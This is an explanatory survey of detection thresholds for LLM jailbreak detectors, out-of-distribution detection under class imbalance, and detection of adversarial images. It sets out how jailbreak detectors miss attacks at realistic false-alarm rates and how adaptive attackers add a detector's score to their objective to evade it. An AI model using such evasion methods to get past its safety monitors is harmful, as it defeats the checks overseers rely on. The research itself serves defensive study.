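A working detector operates at one threshold, whichever area one prefers. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond AUROC* for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce something it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, compares the chatbot's internal response to a prompt with its responses to 1,600 harmless and malicious reference prompts. They set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At the same threshold, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four chatbots it was attached to.

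With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but not to these levels. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts gave fewer false alarms. The kind of prompt mattered more than the number, because real users write differently from the people who compile instruction sets.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but more attacks were missed. For the chatbot Llama-2, average detection over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 91.8% on one kind of attack but caught only 0.2% of those prompts. This can happen when the attacks get similar scores. If every attack scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, AUROC would be 92%, yet a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks.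 Lowering the threshold slightly can then catch many more attacks. For Llama-2, letting false alarms rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection of the same kind of attack from 11.4% to 100%.

Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high for a system with many users. With a target of 1%, none of the detectors that read the chatbots' internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although their average AUROC was as high as 96.2%. The attackers in this study used published prompts and did not try to evade the detectors.

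Human reviewers who check a detector's alarms can also miss rare events. People miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in baggage scans, when the targets are rare than when they are common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Filtering inputs with a detector makes targets more common among the cases reviewers examine, but they can still be rare. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 1% of alarms were real.

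## Do systems trained on unbalanced data mistake the rare for the unknown?

A classifier with an OOD detector can confuse rare inputs with unknown ones in either direction. It may reject an input from a tail class as an outlier, or accept an outlier and label it as a head class. Training on unbalanced data makes both errors more likely.

### How imbalance produces both errors

At the usual $K$ of 100, the ten classes of CIFAR-10-LT shrink steadily from 5,000 images to 50, so the most frequent class holds 40% of the images and the rarest 0.4%. Suppose a classifier has learned these proportions and gives accurate probabilities. An outlier that looks no more like one class than another provides no evidence, so the classifier relies on the proportions alone and gives the most frequent class a probability of 40%.

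If an image from the rarest class has features that are 100 times as likely in that class as in any other, this evidence only cancels the imbalance. The rarest and most frequent classes then each get a probability of 29%.

| Highest class probability | Balanced training set | CIFAR-10-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier with no evidence for any class | 10% | 40% |
| Image from the rarest class, evidence of 100 to 1 | 92% | 29% |

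Softmax confidence easily separates the two inputs when the model is trained on balanced classes. After long-tailed training, the outlier gets higher confidence than the rare image, so a threshold of 35% would reject the rare image and accept the outlier as a member of the largest class.

Logit adjustment would restore the balanced column, but only if the network can extract evidence of 100 to 1. A network that has seen 50 examples of a class often can't. Its confidence is then low on new members of the class, as it is on outliers, because neither look much like anything in the training set.

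### Tail classes among the outliers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, were the first to demonstrate the problem across standard detectors. They trained each of six methods on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-10-LT, and tested them on six sets of outliers. In the table, "false alarms" is the share of ordinary images that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. NTOM trains the classifier to put sample outliers in one extra class.

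| | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | False alarms, balanced | False alarms, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.9% | 72.3% | 52.5% | 66.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.7% | 89.9% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| NTOM | 96.9% | 92.9% | 15.0% | 29.0% |

The group also plotted the features of networks trained with outlier exposure. After balanced training, the outliers lay apart from all ten classes. After long-tailed training, they still lay apart from frequent classes such as airplanes and birds but overlapped heavily with horses and ships, which are rare in CIFAR-10-LT. The balanced network separated horses and ships from the outliers, so these classes aren't inherently hard to distinguish from them.

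Some of the drop could come from the smaller dataset rather than the imbalance, because CIFAR-10-LT has only about 12,400 images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. A balanced set of 12,400 images would have been a useful control, like the random removals in the cyclone experiment.

Separate scores for head and tail classes make that explanation less likely. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) report that outlier exposure on CIFAR-10-LT had an AUROC of 96.0% for head classes against outliers, almost as high as Wang and colleagues' figure for balanced training, but only 82.6% for tail classes. A threshold that accepted 95% of head-class images also accepted 21% of the outliers, while one that accepted 95% of tail-class images accepted 72% of them. On CIFAR-100-LT, the group also observed both errors directly,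 as outliers received confident head-class labels and tail-class images had much higher outlier scores than head-class images.

Wang and colleagues combined a good detector, outlier exposure, with two good corrections for imbalance on CIFAR-10-LT, and detection did not improve. The AUROC was 89.9% for outlier exposure alone, 89.5% with logit adjustment and 89.3% with reweighting. Outlier exposure already trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier, which should weaken the 40% fallback. The remaining problem is probably a lack of examples, which neither correction supplies.

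### Training the rare and the unknown apart

Wang and colleagues' own method, PASCL, pulls together the features of images from the same tail class and pushes them away from those of sample outliers. It leaves the head classes alone because they are already well separated and would otherwise dominate the training. It doesn't pull the sample outliers together either, since they have nothing in common except being outliers. Detection improved only slightly, from 89.8% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10-LT and from 66.3% to 68.0% on ImageNet-LT. Classification accuracy on the tail classes of ImageNet-LT rose much more, from 20.9% to 36.3%, helped by a final stage of training with logit adjustment.

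*EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) adds several abstention classes to the classifier, three for CIFAR-10-LT and 30 for CIFAR-100-LT. The sample outliers used in training are unlabelled and too varied to fit well in one class, so each training step assigns an outlier to the abstention class that scores highest for it and then strengthens that choice. In use, the outlier score is the total probability of the abstention classes. EAT also pastes pieces of tail-class images onto outlier images and keeps the tail-class label, so that the network has to rely on the object instead of the background. With three classifiers voting, AUROC reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10-LT and 75.5% on CIFAR-100-LT. The abstention classes mattered most. With house numbers as the outliers, removing these classes lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT from 97.9% to 84.9%, while removing the pasted images lowered it only to 96.6%.

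Miao and colleagues' method, COCL, uses a single outlier class and adds two terms to the training loss to correct its two likely mistakes. One term draws tail-class images towards a learned reference point for their class and away from outliers. The other pushes outliers away from head-class images. COCL then applies post-hoc logit adjustment to the finished network, treating the outlier class as if its share of the training set were 1. Because $\log 1=0$, the outlier class's logit stays the same. With $\beta=1$, the logit of the most frequent class in CIFAR-10-LT rises by 0.9 and that of the rarest by 5.5, so a rare image is less likely to be classed as an outlier. COCL had an AUROC of 93.3% on CIFAR-10-LT and 78.3% on CIFAR-100-LT, and raised the figure for tail classes on CIFAR-10-LT from 82.6% to 91.9%. Compared with a plain outlier class on CIFAR-10-LT, logit adjustment alone, which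 needs no extra training, added 2.2 points, while the two training terms together added 1.8. On CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, the training terms added slightly more than logit adjustment did.

All three methods need a large collection of sample outliers. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VMF-GOS*, generate synthetic ones instead, directly in feature space. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and describe each class by a mean direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the class is compact. If $t$ is the cosine of the angle between a feature vector and $\mu$, then for compact classes with many features

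$$\xi = 2\kappa(1-t)$$

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom, where $d$ is the number of features. This distribution has a mean of $d-1$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(d-1)}$. The method draws $\xi$ from between two and three standard deviations above the mean, converts it back to an angle and picks a random direction around $\mu$. With 128 features and a $\kappa$ of 1,000, for instance, typical members of a class lie about 20.5° from its mean direction, and the synthetic outliers form a ring between 23.0° and 24.1°. Every class gets the same number of them, however rare it is. The weak point is that a tail class has few examples from which to estimate $\mu$ and $\kappa$, so its ring may be in the wrong place.

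VMF-GOS scored 91.7% on CIFAR-10-LT, below EAT. On CIFAR-100-LT it scored 77.1%, above EAT but below COCL, which is missing from the paper's results. Its lead over EAT on CIFAR-100-LT depends on one set of outliers, house numbers, where it had an AUROC of 98.4% against EAT's 83.1%. On textures, EAT was ahead by 80.3% to 71.1%. EAT also had the higher average over the five sets other than house numbers, at 73.9% against 72.8%.

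This method's results also depend heavily on the choice of score. On CIFAR-100-LT, its network did slightly worse than an ordinarily trained one with the energy score (70.3% against 71.5%). It did better only with ODIN (77.1% against 71.5%), a score that first nudges each input towards higher confidence. Because the improvement appears with only one of these scores, it is hard to credit to training alone.

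### Repairing the distance measure

Some of the same researchers took up this question in May 2026, in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* Peng and colleagues started from a network trained in the ordinary way, with logit adjustment in the loss but no special preparation for outliers. When they used the Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect outliers, the AUROC was 46.5% on CIFAR-10-LT, which is worse than chance. They traced this to two faults in how the distance handles long-tailed data.

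One fault is that the length of feature vectors varies with class frequency. In the networks the group plotted, vectors from tail classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those from head classes. Two vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths of 10 and 13, are 3 units apart. The distance between vectors therefore reflects how often their classes appeared in training, even when their content is the same.

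The other fault arises when each class has its own covariance matrix. A class with $n$ examples has $n$ deviations from its mean, and because these add up to zero, they span at most $n-1$ directions, so the estimated matrix has a rank of at most $n-1$. With 512 features and 50 examples, at least 463 directions show no variation, and the Mahalanobis formula divides by zero. The standard workaround adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction, but the score for a rare class then depends largely on the choice of $\lambda$. A shift of 0.1 along one of the empty directions adds $0.01/\lambda$ to the squared distance, which is 10 if $\lambda$ is 0.001 and 0.1 if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

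Hyperspherical pooled Mahalanobis (HPM) corrects both faults without retraining the network. It divides each feature vector by its length, $z=h/\|h\|$, and combines the deviations from all $C$ classes and $N$ images into one matrix:

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N-C}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{\top}+\lambda I$$

Each class has its own mean, $\mu_c$, and the classes share only the shape of their spread. The score is again the squared distance to the nearest mean. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors applied to the same ordinarily trained network.

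| Detector | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.3% | 68.0% |
| Energy | 85.1% | 73.4% |
| Mahalanobis, one matrix per class | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| with pooling only | 45.4% | 54.8% |
| with normalised length only | 77.7% | 72.0% |
| with both (HPM) | 85.7% | 78.4% |

Normalising the length produced most of the improvement. Pooling alone achieved little, but it added 8.0 and 6.4 points once the lengths were equal. The rise from 46.5% to 85.7% is large mainly because the starting point was so poor. The energy score already reached 85.1% on the same network, so the practical gain on CIFAR-10-LT is about half a point. The gain of almost five points on CIFAR-100-LT is more persuasive.

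Pooling also assumes that all classes spread around their means in the same way. One class makes up 40% of the images used to estimate the shared matrix for CIFAR-10-LT, and it has a large influence on the result because every image counts equally. The distances would be wrong for a tail class that spreads differently. Still, the shared matrix is probably better than one estimated from a handful of images.

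### Where specialised training still leads

The results on CIFAR-100-LT weaken the case for specialised training. With HPM, the ordinary network scored higher than networks trained with COCL or EAT, and about a point lower than PASCL. The best result across all networks and scores was 82.6%, from PATT, a 2025 specialised method. The ordinary network reached 95% of that figure, and the group's efficiency scores imply that PATT took about twelve times as long to train.

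The efficiency score favors methods that train quickly. It is the logarithm of the ratio of AUROC to training time, so halving the training time adds 0.30, while lowering AUROC from 82.6% to chance level subtracts only 0.22.

Elsewhere in the comparison, specialised training is clearly ahead. On CIFAR-10-LT, PATT with the energy score had an AUROC of 90.2%, and COCL trained with sample outliers had 89.8%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. The widest gap is on ImageNet-100-LT, which has more detailed photographs and uses other ImageNet classes as outliers. HPM scored 88.3% there with PASCL's network and 63.5% with the ordinary one. Every specialised network in that test scored at least 74.9%.

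Peng and colleagues also applied the same six scores to every network, which isolates the quality of the features but leaves some methods without their own detector. EAT normally uses the total probability of its abstention classes, which isn't among the six scores. This may be why EAT peaks at 79.6% on CIFAR-10-LT in their comparison, far below the 92.9% that its developers measured. The paper's results are therefore a good reason to try a repaired distance before complex training, but not to expect the two to perform equally.

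A more accurate classifier isn't always better at detecting outliers. Vaze and colleagues had suggested that a sufficiently accurate classifier would also be a good outlier detector, and Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100-LT with two strong long-tail classifiers. The more accurate one (54.5% against 48.5%) was slightly worse at detecting outliers, with an AUROC of 65.0% against 66.2%. Adding EAT raised the AUROCs to 73.1% and 72.4% respectively and lowered accuracy by at most about two points.

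### Rare diseases and unknown ones

In medicine, the two errors cause different harms. A system that recognises a rare disease can name it, so the doctor can order the right test. If the system never learned the disease, it should withhold a diagnosis and refer the case to a specialist. Rejecting a known rare disease as unknown wastes the system's knowledge and a specialist's time. Labelling an unknown disease as a common one is more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to check the diagnosis.

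Some designers don't try to separate rare conditions from unknown ones. Wang and colleagues describe a skin-disease system by Roy and colleagues that treats every rare condition as an outlier. That is sensible if a specialist will see all the rare cases anyway, but the system never identifies which rare condition a patient has.

In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) try to distinguish the rare from the unknown in photographs of retinas and skin lesions and in slides of colorectal tissue. MARVEL combines three classifiers, trained with no logit adjustment, the normal amount and twice that amount, so that they favour head, middle and tail classes respectively. A fourth component learns only to separate medical images from everyday photographs. The table shows MARVEL's AUROC after training with a $K$ of 50.

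| Outliers | Retina | Skin | Colorectal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Known classes, image badly degraded | 95.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Related medical images from another source | 99.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Unseen classes from the same data set | 59.9% | 54.0% | 69.2% |

The near-perfect scores on everyday photographs are unsurprising because MARVEL trained on such photographs as sample outliers. The bottom row contains the relevant results for an unknown disease. With a threshold that accepts 95% of images from known classes, MARVEL missed 91% of the unseen retinal conditions and 95% of the unseen skin conditions. Random guessing at that threshold would miss 95%. COCL, among the best methods on CIFAR, had an AUROC between 49% and 53% on unseen classes in all three data sets.

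Some of these failures may come from the labels. In the retinal data, "optic disc edema" is a known class and "papilledema" an unseen one, but papilledema is optic disc edema caused by raised pressure in the skull. The paper also lists melanoma as both a known and an unseen skin class, which may be a misprint. If it isn't, no detector could have done well on that test.

The study doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from imbalance, because all of its training sets were unbalanced. Related diseases could be hard to separate even with equal numbers of examples of each. The study also doesn't support the idea that distances are the better signal. On MARVEL's features, the Mahalanobis distance did 17 to 19 points worse than softmax confidence, although Anudeep and Sundaresan did not test HPM.

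### Small pictures and artificial tails

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR's 32-by-32-pixel images. Researchers made some classes rare by deleting images from balanced datasets, so a "rare" class in CIFAR-10-LT may be an ordinary category such as trucks. Real rare classes are often obscure, variable or easily confused with a common class, and deleting images doesn't reproduce these traits. Even for its medical datasets, the MARVEL study changed the class proportions to fit a chosen curve.

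Most networks in these tests are also trained from scratch, while many deployed systems start from a pretrained model. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted the features of a network pretrained on a shrunken version of ImageNet. The tail classes of CIFAR-10-LT overlapped less with outliers than they did in a network trained from scratch with outlier exposure. The group then adapted the pretrained network to the new images and linked each image to its nearest neighbours, so that the network could use information from similar images when processing a tail-class image. This lowered the false-positive rate by 12.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10-LT and 8.5 on CIFAR-100-LT compared with the best earlier methods.

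ImageNet contains plenty of ships and trucks, so these classes were not rare if the pretraining data is counted, much like the rare kitchen tools in object detection. MARVEL's network was also pretrained on ImageNet, which has no retinal diseases, and it still failed on unseen diseases. If pretraining covers a deployed system's rare classes, the overlap between rare and unknown is therefore likely to be smaller than on CIFAR; otherwise, it is likely to persist.

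The benchmarks are least reliable for choosing between methods. Rankings change with the data set, the outliers and the score, and they mean little when the outliers closely resemble the known classes. For example, when networks trained on CIFAR-100-LT were tested with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, outlier exposure, PASCL, EAT, COCL and VMF-GOS all had an AUROC between 61% and 64%. The finding that detectors handle tail classes worse than head classes is much more reliable, since it held for every method that Miao and colleagues tested separately on the two groups.

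That weakness could easily go unnoticed in use. The CIFAR benchmarks have long-tailed training sets but test on equal numbers from every class, so a failure on tail classes visibly lowers the average. But real inputs may arrive in the same proportions as the training data. In CIFAR-10-LT, the four rarest classes make up 4.1% of the training images. At those proportions, a detector allowed to flag 5% of ordinary inputs could reject everything from all four classes and stay within its limit.

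## Can adversarial inputs be detected as anomalies?

Outlier detectors should also catch adversarial images if those images differ measurably from natural ones in their pixels or features. They do catch many attacks designed without the detector in mind, but attackers who take it into account usually get past it. A 2022 theorem helps explain why a detector that stopped these attackers would be surprising.

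### The off-manifold hypothesis

Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static. Natural images occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images, and this region is called the data manifold. A classifier's training examples all come from the manifold, so its answers elsewhere are largely accidents of training and mean little. One hypothesis is that adversarial perturbations push images off the manifold, since they often look like faint noise in a pattern that no camera would produce. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, still treat this as well established, and expect the displacement to change how widely the images' features spread.

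PixelDefend, a 2018 defence, built on this idea. That same year, Lee, Shin and colleagues proposed using a single score, the Mahalanobis distance in feature space, to detect both outliers and adversarial inputs.

The weak form of the hypothesis is that the usual attack methods happen to produce images off the manifold. The strong form is that every adversarial example lies off the manifold. A security system has to rely on the strong form because attackers can change their methods.

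### The 2018 workshop

In December 2018, the US National Academies held a workshop in Berkeley on detecting attacks and anomalies, with funding from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019) summarises the talks, in which speakers expressed both hope and doubt about detecting adversarial inputs as anomalies.

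Terry Boult of the University of Colorado presented OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that labels an input "unknown" if it is too far from every class. OpenMax describes each class by the features of its training examples and fits an extreme value distribution, which models how far the most distant members of the class lie from its centre. Boult showed an adversarial image that OpenMax had labelled "unknown" because its features did not match those of other images.

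But Boult also pointed out that OpenMax and similar methods are meant for inputs far from the training data, while adversarial examples are extremely close to it. His group's attack, LOTS, makes an image's internal features resemble those of a chosen target, instead of changing only the network's final answer. This removes the mismatch that OpenMax relies on. In a test with 12 attackers, LOTS succeeded more than 99% of the time against every stored template. Training a network on LOTS examples improved neither its accuracy nor its robustness. Boult expected that within three to five years a version of LOTS would be able to attack all kinds of systems.

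Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland was less worried. He considered adversarial examples a form of the old outlier problem, and much easier to combat if a person checks the system's output. Yet Defense-GAN, which he presented as a way to detect outliers, was only partially robust, with an accuracy of 55%. Anish Athalye of MIT said that many defences submitted to a leading machine learning conference that year had proved not to be robust.

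### Ten detectors and the attacks that beat them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew the method but could not access the trained detector.

An informed attacker can include the detector in the search for a perturbation. If $A(x)$ is the detector's anomaly score, a common form of the attack is

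$$\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;-\;\lambda\,A(x+\delta)$$

The first term rewards misclassification, the second rewards a low anomaly score, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Most detectors are networks or smooth formulas, so the search used to fool the classifier usually works on both terms at once. The attacker has a lot of freedom, because fooling both the classifier and the detector puts only two conditions on the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

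Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. Against fully informed attackers, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. Attackers without access to the trained detector could build a substitute, create images that fooled it, and use those images against the original.

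A detector by Grosse and colleagues adds an extra class to the classifier and trains it to assign adversarial examples to that class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time. They had to change the images only about 10% more than without the detector, with the average distance from the original rising from 2.05 to 2.26. A similar detector by Gong and colleagues gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, where neither group had claimed success, catching 70% of even the attacks not designed to evade detection meant flagging 40% of ordinary images.

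Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. The detectors had learned to recognise examples made by particular attack methods, which supports only the weak form of the hypothesis. Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way to combine the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the detector works.

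Stutz and colleagues (2019) also found adversarial examples on the data manifold, which contradicts the strong form. This finding is less surprising given that classifiers also make errors on natural images. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, misclassified 8.5% of the natural test images. Suppose a slight change of angle or lighting turns a correctly classified photograph into one of these errors. An attacker can use the second photograph, and because it is natural, a test for unnatural images should not flag it.

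### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

This evidence concerns particular detectors, and someone might still invent a better one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a result that covers every possible detector.

A detector can be viewed as a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A detector that rejects everything fails this definition because it also rejects $x$.

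From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image. (If there is none, it guesses.)

This classifier is correct for every $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, and the proof takes three steps:

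1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and the detector is robust there.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come up empty. The original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and the detector accepts $x$.
3. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ instead. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$. The detector is robust at that distance and did not reject $x'$, so its label for $x'$ is correct.

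So if the detector is robust on an image at $\varepsilon$, the classifier is robust on it at $\varepsilon/2$. For example, if the detector withstands all attacks on 90% of images at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the classifier withstands all attacks on at least 90% of them at $4/255$.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works for one flipped bit but not for two, since 000 with two flips is closer to 111. In Tramèr's proof, the natural image corresponds to the valid message and the perturbation corresponds to the flipped bits.

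The constructed classifier is far too slow to use. With $\varepsilon/2=4/255$, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take about nine values, which gives roughly $10^{2931}$ images to check. A faster search might miss the accepted images, and the proof only works if the search always finds one.

A similar argument shows the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has an image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it to which the classifier gives a different label. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by $\varepsilon$ and gets a wrong label accepted. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one, including the point halfway back to $x$. But that point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, which contradicts the assumption that the classifier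 is robust on $x$. The drawback is that the detector also rejects natural images on which the classifier isn't robust.

Detection is therefore easier than classification by a factor of two in the perturbation budget, if computing time is ignored. The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks with stickers or patches, whose size people usually measure by the number of neighbouring pixels changed.

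### Twelve detectors that looked too good

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated the robust accuracy with detection as at least 100% minus the sum of the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. He then compared the result with the best robust classifier of the time at half the attack budget. The table shows five of these detectors: the Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Shin and colleagues, an early one by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and those of Miller et al., Raghuram et al. and Roth et al. Each budget limits either the change to each number in the image or the total change, measured as a straight-line distance.

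| Detector | Data | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Claimed accuracy with detection, at $\varepsilon$ | Best classifier, at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017 | ImageNet | 10/255 per number | 76% | 30% |
| Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per number | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in total | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 in total | 56% | 10% |
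| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 66% | 79% |

In 12 of the 14 cases, including the first four rows, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, though none of the developers had reported such an advance. On handwritten digits, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the digit with another.

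Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Tramèr reads their figures as claims about all attacks. Some developers may have intended a weaker claim, but a security claim should be read that way. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

Tramèr's suspicion also assumes that slow robust classifiers are no easier to build than fast ones, since the implied classifier is slow. Tramèr does not rule out that they are easier, but nobody knows how to use the extra computation to gain robustness. Robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of training data instead. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and still do much worse on new ones, and the theorem's construction uses no more training data than the detector did.

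Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at half that budget, 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier had 33%.

### Detectors of 2026 under adaptive attack

Developers now often attack their own detectors. *GeoDetect* (2026), which covers models that combine images and text, includes tests against attackers who know the detector's score and how its threshold is set, but not which clean images it uses for comparison.

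Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. They then train it to assign the original labels to images altered to mislead both networks. For a new input, the anomaly score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for the label the classifier predicted.

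The table shows how many successful attacks got past each detector at a budget of 8/255, when the attacker optimised against that detector's score. At its threshold, the verifier flagged 5% to 6% of ordinary images. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% | 79.1% |
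| Softmax confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 2.7% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

The last column is stronger evidence against the off-manifold hypothesis than the bypass rates are. AUROCs this far below 50% show that the attacks made the images look more typical than normal images, at least by the measures used for detection.

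The verifier is an improvement, but little of the improvement comes from anomaly detection. Without adversarial training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0% in one test. It works because it is a fairly robust classifier whose output counts toward the decision, as Tramèr's theorem would suggest. The method's other main component, which makes the training attacks resemble the target class internally, slightly reduced detection. The verifier was also less accurate than the classifier on clean images (85.7% against 93.4%).

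Tramèr's formula converts the verifier's results on CIFAR-10 to a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 8/255. This figure is believable, because the best classifier in his comparison had 79% at 4/255, and a search with unlimited computation could have turned that classifier into a detector with 79% at 8/255. The theorem therefore allows much better detectors than the verifier, if someone can make the search fast.

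The verifier's protection also depends on how the attacker measures the change. When the attack limited the total change to 3.0 instead of limiting each number, it got past the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on house numbers, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. The verifier trained on a budget of 8/255 per number, which allows a total change of at most 1.7 in a CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 in a full-size STL-10 image, which is nine times as large. A limit of 3.0 is therefore well above the training budget for CIFAR-10 but below it for full-size STL-10 images.

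*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector when its owner replaces the classifier it protects. The adapted detectors had an average AUROC of 87.7% over four adaptive attacks at 8/255, three data sets and three changes of network, compared with 84.0% for detectors trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data for the new network, training from scratch was better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. The attacks always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. Carlini and Wagner's experience suggests that an attacker who tuned these weights might do better.

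Low base rates are a problem for these detectors too. If 1 in 10,000 images were adversarial, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the verifier's alarms on CIFAR-10 would be real.

### Testing a batch of inputs

A system that receives many inputs can test them together. Suppose adversarial images score half a standard deviation higher than natural ones on some measure, which is too little to identify any single image as adversarial. But the average score of 50 natural images varies by only $1/\sqrt{50}\approx 0.14$ standard deviations, so the average for 50 adversarial images would be higher by about 3.5 times that amount.

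Zhou and colleagues compare a batch of images with a clean reference set by measuring how widely the features spread and how much each image's features change when they add a little random noise to it. To set the threshold, they shuffle the two sets together many times and see how large a difference arises by chance. This guarantees that at most 5% of clean batches raise an alarm, if the clean inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set. A harmless change in the inputs can also trigger the test.

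The test caught every batch of ten or more inputs from CIFAR-10 attacks at 4/255 that were not designed to evade it. An adaptive attack lowered detection to 81.8% for batches of ten, but the test still caught 99.8% of batches of 20. Combining the two measures was essential, because the spread of features alone caught every batch of ten from the non-adaptive attacks but only 18.6% from the adaptive one. An attacker can therefore largely remove the displacement that the off-manifold hypothesis predicts.

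Those batches contained only adversarial images. Mixing in clean images weakens the signal. With 10 adversarial images in a batch of 50, the average in the example above would shift by only 0.7 times its normal variation, and the combined test caught 35% of such batches even when the attack wasn't adaptive. On a busy service, the test is therefore unlikely to catch an attacker who needs only one image to succeed.

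### Catching an attack in progress

Attackers who cannot see inside a model often have to search for an adversarial example by submitting an image, checking the model's answer, altering the image slightly and trying again. According to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, two common attacks of this kind need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries for one adversarial example. A long run of nearly identical queries is suspicious even though each one may look harmless, so the defender can look for signs of such a search instead of deciding whether each image is natural.

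Early systems compared queries only within each account, so an attacker could evade detection by spreading them over several accounts. Blacklight, from 2022, compares queries from all users using short fingerprints. However, it can mistake harmless queries for an attack when they are nearly identical, as successive frames from a security camera are.

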